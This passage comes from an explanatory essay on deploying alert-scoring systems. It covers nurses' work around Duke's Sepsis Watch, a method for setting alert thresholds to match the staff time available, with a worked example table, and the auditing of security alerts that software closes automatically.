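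*Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* puts the daily load at 14 patients who met the sepsis criteria and another seven at high risk. If reading the chart, reaching the doctor and following up took 20 minutes per patient, the nurses would need seven hours a day. The review also says Sepsis Watch improved compliance with sepsis treatment standards, but the percentages it gives are from before the launch, so they cannot show an improvement.

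Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. One nurse always mentioned something from the patient's chart to show that the call was not a "cold call". The nurses believed that the model had improved care, partly because the project team had shown them data on its success. The doctors were less convinced. One described every call as an interruption. Another said that whenever they ordered blood cultures, a call came an hour later, which suggests that the model's output reflected the doctor's own suspicion. A doctor also recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without a call.

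Screening patients away from the bedside caused its own difficulties. Nurses were uncomfortable judging patients on little information, so they often waited for more to appear in the record before calling. If the doctor was resuscitating someone, the nurses could wait another hour or two. One nurse said that telling a doctor they had never met to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well".

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2018) studied this work at Duke through about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins call it "repair work", because a new system disrupts working relationships and someone has to mend them. The nurses did most of it, including managing the professional hierarchy between themselves and the doctors, and the hospital often overlooked or undervalued it. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* adds that the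 nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules. If a hospital budgets staff time only for reading scores, this work will fall to people who have no time for it.

### Setting the threshold from the time available

A hospital can decide how many cases its staff can check properly and set the threshold to match. If staff have *S* minutes a day and a check takes *t* minutes, they can check *S* / *t* patients. With *A* admissions a day, the number of alerts at a given threshold is

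*N* = *A* × [*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

where *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate. The hospital picks the lowest threshold at which *N* is no greater than *S* / *t*.

Suppose a hospital admits 100 patients a day, and its sepsis rate and model match those that Schertz and colleagues measured in North Carolina. Its nurses have 15 hours a day for alerts and each alert takes 30 minutes, so they can check 30 patients a day. The last column assumes that when there are more than 30 alerts, the nurses check 30 of them in no particular order.

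| Alert when the score is at least | Alerts a day | Septic patients flagged | Septic patients checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 95% | 59% |
| 6 | 39 | 92% | 70% |
| 8 | 29 | 85% | 85% |
| 10 | 21 | 78% | 78% |

The nurses reach the largest number of septic patients with a threshold of 8, although a threshold of 5 flags the most. At 8, about three septic patients a week get no alert. If the nurses kept the threshold at 5 and always took the highest scores first, they would see nearly the same 30 patients. The real cut-off would still be about 8, but nobody would have chosen it or recorded how many septic patients it misses.

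The hospital can also estimate the extra work a lower threshold would create. Lowering it from 8 to 6 would add about 11 alerts a day and flag one more septic patient roughly every five days, so each additional septic patient would take about 57 checks, or 28 hours of nursing time. Managers may decide that the extra nursing time is worth paying for, since a threshold the current staff can handle may still be too high to keep patients safe. The benefit would be smaller than the number of extra patients flagged, because in North Carolina doctors had often begun to act before the score reached 8.

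The hospital needs to repeat the calculation when conditions change. A 43 per cent rise in alerts, like the one at the start of the pandemic, would take it from 29 alerts a day to 41, well beyond what its nurses could check.

The hospital should keep the scores of patients below the threshold and compare them with later diagnoses. It can also have someone review a few of those patients' records each day. Reviewing five a day, chosen at random from all unflagged patients, would find about 10 septic patients in a year, compared with about 25 if the five came from patients scoring between 5 and 8. Some of the sample should still come from the lowest scores, where the model's worst mistakes would be.

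A SOC can use the same method, and should record the alerts it cannot investigate as unreviewed instead of closing them as harmless.

### Letting software close alerts openly

A SOC can let software close alerts that will never justify an analyst's time, as long as the SOC specifies exactly which ones. "Low-severity alerts" is too broad, because a real attack can have a low score. A better rule might close network-scan alerts from the company's own scanner during its scheduled hours and require a person to review anything else that machine does.

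The rule needs a named owner who approves changes and answers for mistakes. Al Wahsh and colleagues concluded that each alert needs such an owner after its launch. A rule that closes alerts needs one even more, because nobody will complain about alerts they no longer see. The rule should also expire unless the owner renews it. Mayo's isolation alert went wrong when the masking policy changed, and a closure rule can go out of date in the same way.

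The log should distinguish alerts that software closed from those an analyst judged harmless. *Artificial intelligence–enabled nursing surveillance for pediatric cancer immunotherapy* (2026) recommends a similar record for hospital alerts, in which each alert is marked as acknowledged, assessed, escalated, resolved, or deferred with a reason. It also recommends that hospitals document threshold changes and keep them reversible, so that a software update cannot alter the thresholds without anyone noticing.

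Someone then has to audit a random sample of the closed alerts. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 closures, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, a rule that closes 25,000 alerts a month could close up to 250 of them wrongly. An owner who cannot accept that number needs a larger sample or a narrower rule. At ten minutes each, 300 checks would take the SOC's four analysts about two days.

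The owner should also check whether the software had closed an alert about every attack discovered by other means. Sophos's count of incidents that its software missed completely measures security outcomes more directly than the number of alerts closed or hours saved, but it includes only attacks that someone eventually discovered.
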